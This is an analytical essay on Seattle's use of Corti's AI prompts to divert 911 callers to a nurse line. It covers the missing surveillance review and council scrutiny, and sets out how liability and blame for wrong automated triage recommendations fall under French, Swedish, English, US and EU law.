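The increase doesn't show how often dispatchers follow the prompts, although The Next Web infers from it that they do so more often than not. Suppose dispatchers diverted 100 callers a week before the prompts and 132 afterwards, all 132 after a prompt. That is a 32% increase whether the software prompted on 140 calls a week or 300, but dispatchers would have followed 94% of the prompts in the first case and 44% in the second. The department would have to release the number of prompts before anyone could tell how much dispatchers rely on them.

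The increase also doesn't show whether callers are better off, because that depends on what happened to the 32 extra callers. The prompts helped correct over-triage by dispatchers if all of those callers had minor problems, but contributed to under-triage if several needed an ambulance.

Lombard told Beekman that the department introduced the prompts so that dispatchers would identify nurse-line calls more consistently. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that he had hoped dispatchers would use the nurse line at more similar rates, but that this hadn't happened. A general rise in diversions can widen the differences between dispatchers. If every dispatcher's rate rose by 32%, one who used to divert 5% of callers would divert 6.6%, and one who used to divert 15% would divert 19.8%. The gap between them would grow from 10 percentage points to about 13, so a caller's chance of getting an ambulance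 would depend more on who answered.

The same result gives some support to the department's claim that dispatchers make the decisions themselves. If they all followed the prompts, their rates should have moved closer together, apart from chance and differences between shifts. They didn't, which suggests that some dispatchers override many prompts or divert many callers without one. The result can't show which dispatchers make better choices.

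Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on calls for sicker patients. He may have meant alerts for emergencies such as cardiac arrest, which would carry a different risk from diverting sicker people. But the department seems to have shown only that the software ran and diversions went up. When Beekman asked a year later, Lombard had no metrics to share on whether the AI improved outcomes.

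### Disclosure without a review

The Seattle Times published Beekman's investigation on 14 June 2026, two and a half years after the prompts began. The department had confirmed the facts in late May, two months after he started asking. It had not told callers or the public about the prompts. The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year but couldn't provide a detailed account of the spending.

The city had also never assessed the prompts under its surveillance ordinance. The 2017 law requires council approval for technology that observes or monitors people in ways that raise concerns about civil liberties or social justice. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman he didn't know "how you escape a surveillance review".

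The department's reason is unclear. The Next Web says a spokesperson told the technology news site GeekWire that Corti's system isn't surveillance because it doesn't store call audio or identify callers. But GeekWire's article contains no such statement, so the department may never have made that argument. The argument would be weak in any case, because the department has put through a review other systems that don't record anything or that also advise dispatchers.

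The Seattle Fire Department has proposed using up to three drones. According to its *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026), the drones would only stream live video to fire staff, without recording it, but the department still drafted a surveillance impact report and scheduled four public meetings. In *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, Garcia (2022) examined the department's computer-aided dispatch system, which recommends the type of unit to send, for the City Auditor.

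A third assessment, the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a different Corti product, not the 911 prompts. This product, Corti Assistant, transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. The department planned to pilot it for at least six months from August. Crews tell patients about the transcription and don't use it if the patient objects. The crews' own notes remain the authoritative record, and they check both the transcript and the summary that a language model makes from it.

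| Fire department technology | What it does | Official scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided dispatch | Recommends which type of unit to send | City Auditor's surveillance review, 2022 |
| Proposed drones | Stream live video of some incidents | Draft surveillance report and public meetings before any launch, 2026 |
| Corti Assistant | Transcribes crews' conversations with patients | Published privacy and AI assessment, 2026 |
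| Corti's live prompts | Suggest diverting 911 callers to nurses | No surveillance review; council questions after press reports, 2026 |

A spelling mistake in a crew's notes will usually do less harm than a wrong diversion, so the scrutiny was nearly the reverse of what the risks warranted. This was partly because the Corti Assistant pilot began after the press had exposed the prompts and Lombard had promised that the department would be open about AI from then on.

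A 911 caller still has much less choice than a patient in the pilot. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that people call 911 because they have to. He argued that someone wrongly diverted "has a right to know how it happened". Before June 2026, such a person had no reason to ask whether software had prompted the dispatcher.

### The council's questions

On 8 September 2026, Councilmember Bob Kettle questioned fire officials at a meeting of his public safety committee. Scoggins defended the system, saying that calls were rising quickly and the department had a limited number of units to send. The Seattle Fire Department received 197,926 calls and sent units to 108,763 incidents in 2025, according to its own figures.

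This is a good argument for having a nurse line, and some callers with minor problems may prefer a clinic appointment. But diverting a call to a nurse avoids an ambulance trip only if the nurse doesn't then send an ambulance. When the nurse does send one, the patient waits longer for it. The rise in diversions therefore overstates the number of trips avoided, by an amount the city hasn't published.

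Kettle was more concerned about the waits. Scoggins told him that tracking them was up to AMR, because callers with lower-level problems were "now out of our system". Kettle replied that residents might not see the distinction, since AMR works for the city. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) also reports that Scoggins acknowledged the gap in tracking. Some other cities track these ambulances and hold them to time limits, so it is technically possible. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change. Scoggins told Beekman that the department hadn't yet asked for one.

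The committee was less concerned about the AI itself. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed dispatchers' ability to refuse a prompt and said it was important to keep humans "in the loop". Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program but gave no details.

The story about the 2019 memo appeared on 5 November. FireRescue1 reports that experts wanted the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. Suspending it would leave the nurse line open, and dispatchers could still divert callers on their own judgement. The suspension would do harm if the prompts have been correcting a lot of over-triage, but the department has published no evidence that they have.

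NewsBreak reported that the university's medical arm had not yet shared results or a timetable, and that the mayor's office had promised a public update on all the city's AI in early 2027. To show whether diversions were safe, the evaluation will need AMR's waiting times and patients' hospital records, since a count of how often dispatchers agreed with the prompts wouldn't be enough.

The city's general AI policy may apply if the department expands the system. The Urbanist reports that staff must complete a racial equity toolkit, the city's method for assessing effects on different racial groups, before using AI in a new way. Prompts on higher-acuity calls would presumably count as a new use.

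### What a dispatcher's final say can guarantee

Seattle dispatchers have the final say, so someone who has heard the caller can always reject a bad prompt. If a woman reports only a sore leg but is struggling to finish her sentences, the dispatcher can send an ambulance regardless of the prompt. Dispatchers aren't penalized for rejecting prompts, which makes this easier. Emily Brice, who co-directs a Washington health-law nonprofit, warned in Beekman's investigation that rewarding dispatchers for agreeing with the AI could erode this protection. Seattle isn't known to do that, but its medical director has publicly celebrated a rise in diversions, and dispatchers know how few ambulances are free.

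The dispatcher's final say does not protect a caller after the transfer. A nurse then decides whether to order an ambulance, AMR decides when it comes, and the contract sets no time limit. A dispatcher might divert someone with knee pain, assuming an ambulance would arrive within an hour or two if the nurse ordered one. If it takes ten hours, the caller may come to harm even though the dispatcher's decision was reasonable.

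Having the final say also doesn't help dispatchers learn which prompts to distrust. Suppose a dispatcher works 200 shifts a year and diverts two callers per shift, and one in 200 of those callers is seriously ill. The dispatcher will send about two seriously ill people to the nurse line each year and may never hear about either of them. The other 398 diversions will seem to confirm that the prompts are safe.

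Managers could find a pattern across thousands of diversions, but only if someone records what happened after each one. The fire department could start by counting repeat 911 calls, because a diverted caller who gets no help may call again, as Hogan did several times. Its own dispatchers receive those calls, so it wouldn't need to renegotiate AMR's contract to count them.

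## Who is legally liable when a recommendation was wrong?

Someone harmed by a wrong recommendation has the best chance of winning damages if the dispatch centre answered the call, promised help and then handled the case carelessly. A claim that too few call-takers were on duty is much harder to win. Prosecutors occasionally charge individual dispatchers, but the homicide charges in the three cases described below all failed.

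Those cases, and the civil judgments after them, concern decisions that people made without AI, so this section's claims about automated recommendations are inferences from general rules. The settlement over Pamela Hogan's death in Seattle ended her estate's claim against AMR without a ruling, so it doesn't show how a court would assign liability for such a recommendation.

A negligence claim has four parts. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would, and the breach must have caused an injury that a court can compensate. Civil courts generally ask whether each part is more likely than not to be true. In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to meet a much higher standard of proof.

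### Prosecuting a dispatcher

Dispatchers seldom pay damages themselves, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. Their main personal risk is a criminal charge, and that risk depends heavily on the offence.

Naomi Musenga, 22, called for help in Strasbourg at the end of 2017. A fire-service call-taker transferred her to the medical dispatch centre, where another call-taker spoke to her harshly and didn't pass her to a doctor. She died in hospital a few hours later. According to IGAS's *Enquête sur les circonstances ayant conduit au décès d’une jeune patiente* (2024), an inquiry by France's social affairs inspectorate, two doctors were in the room, and under national guidance, a doctor should assess every call. The inspectors also criticised the centre's general procedure.

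The involuntary homicide case against the medical call-taker ended before trial. Medical experts had found that Musenga was already beyond treatment when she called, so the call-taker's negligence hadn't caused her death, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Décès de Naomi Musenga* reports. The call-taker went on trial for failing to assist a person in danger, an offence that doesn't require proof that help would have worked. In July 2024, a Strasbourg court convicted her and gave her a 12-month suspended sentence, two months more than the prosecutor had requested. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Affaire Musenga* (2024) adds that she had to pay the family €15,000 for legal fees and had ten days to appeal.

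In July 2020, Kelly Titchenell called 911 in Pennsylvania because her mother, Diania Kronk, was unresponsive and turning yellow. The dispatcher, Leon Price, said he would send an ambulance but repeatedly insisted on having Kronk's consent, although she couldn't speak, according to EMS1. He never sent one, and Kronk died of internal bleeding the next day. Two years later, a county detective charged Price with involuntary manslaughter, a rare charge for a dispatcher according to The Bradford Era's *Pa. dispatcher who didn’t send ambulance charged in 2020 death* (2022).

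The district attorney at the time also charged three county emergency officials. A judge dismissed the charges against them and the lesser charges against Price, but let the manslaughter charge go forward. A new district attorney, Brianna Vanata, then dropped the case a week before trial. Titchenell told CBS News (*Charges dropped against former Pittsburgh-area dispatcher who didn't send ambulance*) that Vanata didn't think she had enough evidence to win. In an interview published by The Independent, Vanata said there was "just no criminal culpability here".

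The Swedish case was decided on causation. On 30 January 2011, Emil Linnell, 23, repeatedly called SOS Alarm, a company that runs emergency lines. He was struggling to breathe and lost consciousness several times while talking to a nurse, who decided that his symptoms weren't serious enough for an ambulance. Linnell died of a ruptured spleen. Prosecutors charged the nurse with aggravated manslaughter. The Local's *Nurse acquitted of ambulance call death* reports that the trial court had no doubt the nurse should have sent an ambulance, but acquitted him because the prosecution hadn't proved that one would have saved Linnell. An appeals court also cleared him on similar grounds, according to The Local's *Nurse cleared over ambulance call death* (2013).

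French prosecutors could still win after failing to prove causation because they could charge the separate offence of failing to help a person in danger. England and most US states do not generally make it a crime to fail to help a stranger in danger.

An automated recommendation would probably help the defence in cases like these. To convict someone of failing to assist, a French prosecutor has to show that they knew about the danger and chose not to act. A low-priority code would support a call-taker's claim that she didn't realise how ill the patient was, though a recording of the patient begging for help would count heavily against her. Manslaughter charges usually require recklessness or gross negligence, and it is hard to call someone grossly negligent for following an approved system's recommendation.

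Departing from the recommendation has the opposite effect. If software had marked Linnell as urgent, the nurse's refusal would have left a time-stamped record that he had dismissed a warning. A dispatcher worried about prosecution therefore has a reason to accept a low priority that seems wrong, and a much stronger reason not to lower a high one.

### England: accepting the call creates the duty

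The leading English case began with an asthma attack on 16 February 1991. A doctor visiting the patient rang the London Ambulance Service at 4:25 p.m. and asked for an ambulance to come immediately. The service agreed, and in two later calls its staff said the ambulance was minutes away. It took 40 minutes, and a crew member falsified the arrival time. The trial judge found that the ambulance should have arrived at least 14 minutes sooner, and that the patient would then very probably not have gone into respiratory arrest. He awarded her £362,377.

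The ambulance service appealed, arguing that it owed her no duty of care. Earlier judgments had held that a fire brigade isn't liable to a property owner merely for arriving late, and had given the police similar protection. In the Court of Appeal's *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000), Lord Woolf replied that an ambulance service is more like a hospital. A fire brigade has to consider the whole street, but a delay to this ambulance could hurt only the woman waiting for it. He concluded that "the acceptance of the call in this case established the duty of care".

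The service's assurances also mattered because patients who hear that help is coming stop looking for other help. The doctor said that if she had known about the 40-minute wait, she would probably have asked the patient's husband to drive them to hospital.

Lord Woolf said that if several people were hurt in one accident and a less seriously injured person was taken to hospital first because of an error of judgement, a court would be most unlikely to find negligence. This reasoning would protect many honest mistakes in choosing between patients, including those made with a risk score like the one in the Swedish trial.

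A dispatch centre still owes the caller a duty of care when software recommends the priority, but the software gives both sides more to argue about whether the centre breached that duty. Following an approved recommendation is good evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence, because a reasonable call-taker might have raised the priority of a man who couldn't finish a sentence. The claimant can also argue that the centre chose bad software, set the alert threshold badly or ignored complaints. The centre gains little in a civil case by blaming the call-taker, because it is legally responsible for its call-takers' actions as well as its own choices.

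Diversion is harder to fit into *Kent*, because the centre hasn't agreed to send an ambulance. However, *Darnley v Croydon* (2018) suggests that the duty extends further. In that case, a hospital receptionist wrongly told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to five hours. He left and suffered permanent brain damage, and the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give him misleading information about the wait. A dispatch centre could well face the same argument if its automated message wrongly told callers that an ambulance was close.

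A caller still in the queue has a weaker claim. Williams, a legal scholar at Sheffield Hallam University, points to a 1968 ruling that a hospital owes careful treatment to a sick person who reaches its open emergency department. A claimant could argue that ringing 999 is equivalent to walking through the door. The centre would reply that it had not accepted the call because nobody had answered it.

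### The United States: immunity and the public duty doctrine

American public bodies once had broad immunity from lawsuits. Washington state abolished most of it in the 1960s and made governments liable to the same extent as private people or companies. That standard was difficult to apply to the many government duties that no private company has, such as policing, so courts used the public duty doctrine. Under this doctrine, a person can sue only if the government owed a duty to them in particular, rather than to the public as a whole.

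In *Munich v. Skagit Emergency Communications Center* (2012), the Washington Supreme Court considered a case in which a human call-taker had assigned the wrong priority. William Munich called 911 from his garage after a neighbour fired a rifle at him. The call-taker told him twice that a deputy was on the way, and he agreed to wait, although the garage held three unlocked vehicles with their keys inside. She coded the call as priority two instead of priority one, so the deputy didn't use his lights and siren and drove only slightly above the speed limit.

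About seven minutes later, Munich called again while running from the neighbour, who was still shooting. The deputy then sped up, but he arrived two minutes after the neighbour had killed Munich.

Munich's estate relied on an exception to the doctrine for people with a "special relationship" to the public body, which can arise when a person relies on an express promise of help. The defendants pointed out that the promise was true, since a deputy was coming. The court held that this didn't matter, because a dispatch centre can make a true promise and then carry it out negligently. The estate could continue its lawsuit, but the judges didn't decide whether the call-taker had been negligent or whether a faster deputy would have saved Munich.

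Washington has since made such claims easier. Delaura Norg called 911 when her husband was having a heart attack, and the dispatcher gave crews the correct address, three blocks from the nearest fire station. The crews drove past the building to a nursing home that often needed help, and took about 16 minutes to reach him. A majority of the Washington Supreme Court held in *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023) that once the city had begun to respond, it owed the couple the same duty of reasonable care that a private ambulance company would. The public duty doctrine didn't apply, so the couple didn't need an exception to it.

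Justice Madsen dissented. She argued that a city fire department, unlike a private company, must serve everyone who dials 911, and that the majority was creating "virtually limitless liability". The majority answered that the state legislature had chosen to treat public and private bodies the same.

Neither judgment is much help to someone whose call goes unanswered. The *Norg* majority noted that the couple weren't complaining about an unanswered call, and it distinguished their case from *Cummins v. Lewis County*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 2006. In *Cummins*, a man gave his address, said he was having a medical emergency and hung up before anyone had promised help. A dispatcher suspected a prank and sent a police officer instead of an ambulance. The man died of a heart attack, and his widow lost her case. A caller who gives up after five minutes of ringing has had even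 less contact with the centre.

In many other states, a claimant also has to overcome an immunity statute, which can block a claim even where the public duty rule doesn't apply. The Illinois Supreme Court abolished that rule in *Coleman v. East Joliet Fire Protection District* (2016), a case in which a woman called 911 because she couldn't breathe and crews failed to reach her in time. But state law still protected the defendants from ordinary negligence claims, so her family had to show "willful and wanton" misconduct, which is close to deliberate disregard for safety.

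Under a statute like that, an automated recommendation could decide the case, because a dispatcher who accepts a plausible low priority has hardly disregarded anyone's safety on purpose. The claimant's best evidence would be earlier documents showing that managers knew about a problem and did nothing. A memo like the one Seattle's technology officer wrote in 2019 would help a claimant if the harm matched the risk it described.

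### Why courts avoid staffing decisions

In *Kent*, an ambulance was free and nobody else needed it. Lord Woolf warned that "different considerations could apply" if someone sued over a shortage of ambulances or crews, and that such questions might not suit the courts. His reasoning follows a distinction in English law between making a discretionary decision, which courts are reluctant to judge, and carrying it out, which they judge more readily.

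Courts have good reasons for this reluctance. A judge hears from the family of one person who waited too long, but not from the people who would have lost a bus route or a hospital bed to pay for more call-takers. There is also no legal rule for weighing waiting times against other public services, whereas voters can remove a council that makes the trade-off badly. If every long wait led to damages, a centre might also have to pay claims with money it needed for staff.

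However, calling a decision "policy" can protect a simple mistake from liability. Washington's courts have partly addressed this. Under *Evangelical United Brethren Church v. State* (1965), a public body is immune for decisions that involve basic policy and require policy judgement. In *King v. City of Seattle* (1974), the state's supreme court added that the public body must show it actually weighed the risks and advantages.

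That condition would protect some capacity settings much better than others. A council that debates its budget and accepts an 85% answering target instead of 90% has clearly made a policy choice. An overflow threshold set years ago and never reviewed looks much less like one. A planner who forgets to include wrap time in a spreadsheet has made an arithmetic error in carrying out the council's policy, which a claimant could argue is ordinary carelessness. The centre would answer that forecasting is part of deciding how to spend limited money, and some courts would probably agree.

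An automated forecast could help either side in a liability dispute. Managers who compared the forecast with recent call volumes, discussed the cost and approved a roster have a record of weighing the risks. If the software sent its number straight into the roster, it is difficult to identify anyone who weighed them.

French judges have treated understaffing as negligence in a criminal case about a Paris hospital. A woman arrived at the Lariboisière emergency department at 7 p.m. on 17 December 2018 and stayed in the waiting room, without care or monitoring, until staff found her in cardiac arrest at about 6 a.m. Prosecutors charged the public hospital trust instead of the nurses on duty. In its *Jugement de la 31ème chambre du tribunal correctionnel de Paris* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris found the trust negligent because its management knew about a chronic shortage of staff and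 unsuitable premises and hadn't taken the necessary steps.

The court nevertheless acquitted the trust. French criminal law required certainty that the negligence had caused the death, and doctors had testified that 10% to 20% of patients with an infection this severe die even with prompt and suitable treatment. The infection was also hard to diagnose, because the woman had only a fever when she arrived. A civil court, which can accept less than certainty, might have reached a different result on the same evidence.

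### The company that supplied the software

A claimant can sue a provider for negligence, but would need to show what the developers did wrong, and the company holds most of that evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), allows an easier claim because it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. Products under the directive include software, such as AI systems and programs that a centre uses over the internet.

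The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, which Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists among the main changes. For example, the court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose the evidence or if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements, which could include the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. The company can rebut these presumptions.

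Proving a defect in automated triage may still be difficult. Under fixed rules, an investigator might find a table entry that coded crushing chest pain as heartburn, which most judges would readily call a defect. A statistical model, however, makes some mistakes even when it works as intended. The Copenhagen model missed some cardiac arrests, though fewer than dispatchers did. If the provider had disclosed the expected miss rate, one missed arrest wouldn't show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The family would have a stronger case if the model performed much worse than advertised, or missed far more arrests among callers with a particular accent.

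A provider may also argue that the dispatcher should have caught the error. Under the directive, a company's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. But the dispatcher's mistake could still matter if the provider can show that the tool was safe when staff used it as intended, with a proper check.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Jones Day's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. Dispatch centres keep software for many years, so the older rules, under which the status of software was uncertain, will cover many existing systems for some time. A substantial modification after that date can bring an older system under the new rules. A dispatch centre that makes such a modification itself, for instance by retraining a model in a way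 the provider hadn't planned for, can become liable as a manufacturer.

Member states had to put the directive into national law by the same date, but progress was slow. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by July 2026, and twelve other countries had draft laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Until a country adopts the directive, victims there generally can't enforce it against a private company. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement it. The rest of the United Kingdom has its own 1987 law, written for physical goods.

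The directive deals with manufacturers and leaves claims against a careless dispatch centre to national law. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with those claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family suing a dispatch centre that used AI therefore depends on its own country's rules of evidence.

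American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Some immunity statutes also cover companies. Washington State's statute protects phone companies that supply 911 systems unless they were at least grossly negligent, and an AI provider might try to claim the same protection.

### Contracts that leave the decision to the dispatcher

A provider has an interest in contract terms under which its software only advises and the dispatcher makes every final decision. The contract may also cap the provider's liability, require the centre to train its staff to check the output, or require the centre to reimburse the provider if a caller sues.

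Terms like these determine whether the provider or the dispatch centre bears the cost. The caller never signed the contract, so it can't remove her right to sue either of them, and the EU directive expressly prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The centre can still end up paying if the contract includes a reimbursement clause.

A provider could also cite the wording as evidence that it never meant the software to work without a human check. The claimant would ask what the provider knew about real dispatch rooms. If the provider knows that staff usually accept its recommendations, as they did in the Swedish trial, or advertises how much time the recommendations save, then telling dispatchers to check everything is weak evidence that the provider expected them to do so.

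These contract terms are most harmful where the dispatch centre has immunity. If state law protects the centre from claims of ordinary negligence, and a court accepts the provider's argument that the human decision was the real cause, the contract has helped to assign responsibility to a body that doesn't have to pay.

### An invented case: the dispatcher accepts a wrong low priority

In this invented example, a woman in England calls 999 because her 58-year-old husband has jaw pain and is sweating. Automated triage suggests a low priority. The call-taker can hear him gasping in the background but accepts the suggestion and tells her an ambulance is coming. It arrives after 70 minutes instead of 12, and he dies of a heart attack.

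A manslaughter charge against the call-taker would probably fail. English law requires a serious and obvious risk of death and conduct so bad that it deserves criminal punishment, and the recommendation makes both harder to prove.

The family has a good civil claim against the ambulance service. Under *Kent*, the service owed the patient a duty of care because it had accepted the call. The court can use the recording to judge whether a careful call-taker would have noticed the gasping and raised the priority.

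To prove causation, the family has to show that a prompt ambulance would more likely than not have saved him. Suppose doctors agree that out of 100 such patients, 80 survive if help takes 12 minutes and 40 survive if it takes 70. With the delay, 60 die, and 40 of those would have lived with prompt help:

$$\frac{80-40}{100-40} = \frac{40}{60} \approx 67\%$$

That is more than half, so the family can win. In Washington they would also have a clear duty to rely on, because the call-taker promised help and the service sent it. In Illinois the same family would probably lose, because accepting a recommendation in good faith falls well short of wilful misconduct.

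Suppose instead that the husband wasn't gasping and nothing in the call suggested a heart attack. If the call-taker acted reasonably and the service had tested the software and monitored it properly, nobody was negligent, so the family has no claim against the service. In an EU country with the new rules in force, they could still sue the provider, but they would have to show that a defect caused the mistake and that it wasn't an error even a good system makes. If they can't, no one is liable for the death, even though a wrong recommendation caused it.

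### An invented case: the shift is two call-takers short

This invented case is set on the evening from the capacity example, when the centre needed ten call-takers. The centre's forecasting software predicts too few calls, so the planner rosters eight. A man collapses in cardiac arrest and dies after his daughter waits three minutes for someone to answer her call and tell her how to do chest compressions.

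The dispatchers did nothing wrong, and the person who answered the daughter's call handled it well. The planner relied on a forecast that looked normal. The remaining candidates for liability are the dispatch centre and the provider.

The shortage almost certainly caused the wait. Under the Erlang C formula, about 4.8% of callers wait more than three minutes with eight call-takers, compared with 0.2% with ten. A full shift of ten would therefore have prevented about 96% of waits that long.

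It is much harder to prove that the wait caused the death. Suppose that out of 100 such patients, 30 survive if someone answers immediately and 20 survive after a three-minute wait. The delay kills 10 people, but 80 die in total:

$$\frac{30-20}{100-20} = \frac{10}{80} = 12.5\%$$

Each of the 80 families can show only a one-in-eight chance that the delay caused the patient's death. English law requires a probability of more than a half, and in medical negligence cases it doesn't normally compensate people for losing a smaller chance. All 80 claims would fail, although everyone agrees that ten of the patients would have lived without the delay.

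Some legal systems handle this better. French public hospitals can owe a share of the damages in proportion to the chance of survival the patient lost, and Washington has allowed similar claims in medical malpractice cases. But the daughter would first have to establish that the centre owed her father a duty during the three minutes before it answered, and that a court could judge its staffing. In Washington, her best argument would be that nobody had made a policy choice to roster eight people, since the council's target required ten.

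A claim against the provider depends on why the forecast was wrong. Even the best method in the Quebec study was sometimes far off, so an ordinary forecasting error isn't a defect. If a programming error had made the software drop a day of data, the daughter could probably prove a defect under the new EU rules. She would still face the medical question of whether a faster answer would have saved her father. If the planner had made the forecast in a spreadsheet, she might have no provider to sue.

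In Europe, she might also turn to human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017) that a state can be responsible for a death when a systemic failure denies someone life-saving emergency treatment and the authorities knew, or should have known, about the risk. One badly staffed evening would be unlikely to meet this test, but a shortage that lasts for months while managers receive the figures comes much closer to meeting it.

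Other official responses to a capacity failure don't usually compensate the victims. An inquest like the one into Nick Panagiotopoulos's death doesn't award damages, and the money that CenturyLink and Intrado paid after the 2014 outage went to the US government.

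## When is it fair to blame the dispatcher?

It is fair to blame a dispatcher for a harmful decision if they could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, that they needed to. A call-taker who can hear a man gasping, has time to think and still accepts a low priority usually meets both conditions. But call-takers aren't to blame for a queue that forms because their shift is two people short under a roster someone else wrote weeks earlier.

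Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, says that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. These conditions go back to Aristotle. Thompson limits the excuse of ignorance, because some faults are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial usually followed the risk score, so a manager who installs automated triage should expect some call-taker to accept a bad recommendation, even though the manager can't know who or when.

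### Blame, liability, explanation and repair

Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, while liability is a legal obligation to pay or to accept a penalty. One can exist without the other. A Swedish court acquitted a nurse even though it had no doubt that he should have sent an ambulance. An employer can owe damages for a mistake that none of its managers made.

A dispatch centre also has a duty to explain what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect an account after a failure, and complex technology makes it harder to say who was responsible. If a call was given the wrong priority, a proper account to the family would include what the software recommended, what the call-taker could see and who had approved the settings. The duty to put things right covers apologies, compensation and changes that protect future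 callers.

A centre can have both duties even when nobody is to blame. In the invented heart attack case where the husband wasn't gasping, the call-taker acted reasonably and the family may get no damages. The centre should still tell them that software gave the call a low priority, and check whether the software is doing the same to other callers.

Zicari and colleagues (2021) applied a similarly broad idea of accountability to the Copenhagen cardiac arrest tool in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. Their independent team, which included technical, legal and medical specialists, used guidelines from an expert group set up by the European Commission. Under those guidelines, accountability includes audits, reports of harm and redress, and it starts before a system goes into use. A centre that follows them has to decide in advance who will answer for the tool, rather than look for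 someone to blame after a death.

### Four situations

Suppose the software recommends a low priority for the gasping man on a quiet evening. The call-taker heard him, knew what gasping can mean and could have raised the priority in a moment. It is fair to blame her. The recommendation reduces her blame somewhat, because the centre told her to use the software, and would reduce it further if managers had criticised her for earlier overrides.

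Heavy load limits what a call-taker could reasonably have done. In the staffing example, ten call-takers handle 120 three-minute calls an hour, which leaves each of them about two minutes between calls. With 144 calls and eight call-takers, the gap shrinks to 20 seconds. If all eight then spent an extra 30 seconds checking each recommendation, the load would rise to 8.4 erlangs, more than eight people can handle, and the queue would keep growing. It isn't fair to blame a call-taker for skipping a check that would have left other callers unanswered. A full queue is also a good excuse for missing a subtle clue, but it is a poor excuse for failing to raise the priority of a man she can hear gasping, since that takes almost no extra time.

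The dispatcher who assigns vehicles may see only a code and a short summary, which can hide an error. If a translation error has turned a breathing problem into a cold, he has no reason to doubt the summary, and blaming him would be unfair unless he'd had some other warning, such as a colleague's report of bad summaries earlier that week. Hildt points out that dispatchers in Copenhagen couldn't determine whether an alert was right, because the alerts came without reasons. But they could still question the caller further, so they had some chance of catching a mistake.

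It isn't fair to blame a dispatcher for a problem just because she knows about it, if she has no power to fix it. For example, when the centre set the staffing level weeks earlier, she may know that the shift is short, but she can't fill the empty seats or answer two calls at once.

### The moral crumple zone

People often blame whoever was nearest to the failure, even when that person had limited control over the technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person takes the blame and the technology is protected. Elish covers blame in the press, among the public and in official reports, and leaves legal liability aside.

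She compares accidents by what the people at the controls could see and do.

| Accident | What they could see | What they could do | Who got most of the early public blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant, 1979 | That something was wrong, but not the true level of the cooling water | Too little, without better information or more authority | Control-room staff |
| Air France Flight 447, 2009 | Part of the fault, among many alarms | Lower the nose, though the plane's design and their own inexperience made this harder | Pilots |
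| Therac-25 radiation machine, 1980s | Nothing, apart from patients' reports of pain | Almost nothing | Manufacturer |

On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had known that the sensors could ice up and was beginning to replace them.

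Elish gives the Therac-25 radiation overdoses as a counterexample. They became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the software error. She infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the whole system.

Dispatchers are exposed to this kind of blame because their calls are recorded, and a news programme can play a dispatcher's voice from a mishandled call within days, whereas the only record of a bad roster is a spreadsheet. Dispatchers aren't always blamed, though. The official inquiries into Victoria's unanswered calls criticised the dispatch centre, not its call-takers.

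People can also use the idea to excuse too much. Elish discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were off because Uber's software was driving. But police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Watching the road was her job, and she could have done it, so she deserves some of the blame. Elish doesn't deny that the people in her examples made mistakes. Her argument still applies because the driver's lapse doesn't excuse whoever decided to run the car without automatic braking. Similarly, if a call-taker ignores gasping, that doesn't excuse whoever set the triage software's threshold too low or too high.

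### Is there a responsibility gap?

While Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worries that nobody can justly be blamed. He argues that a manufacturer who sells a machine with instructions passes control to the user, who can then predict what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is. This division of responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning while it works, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict its behaviour. Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines, so nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

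Much dispatch software doesn't fit this argument. Question protocols follow fixed rules, and the researchers in the Swedish trial chose when to retrain its statistical model.

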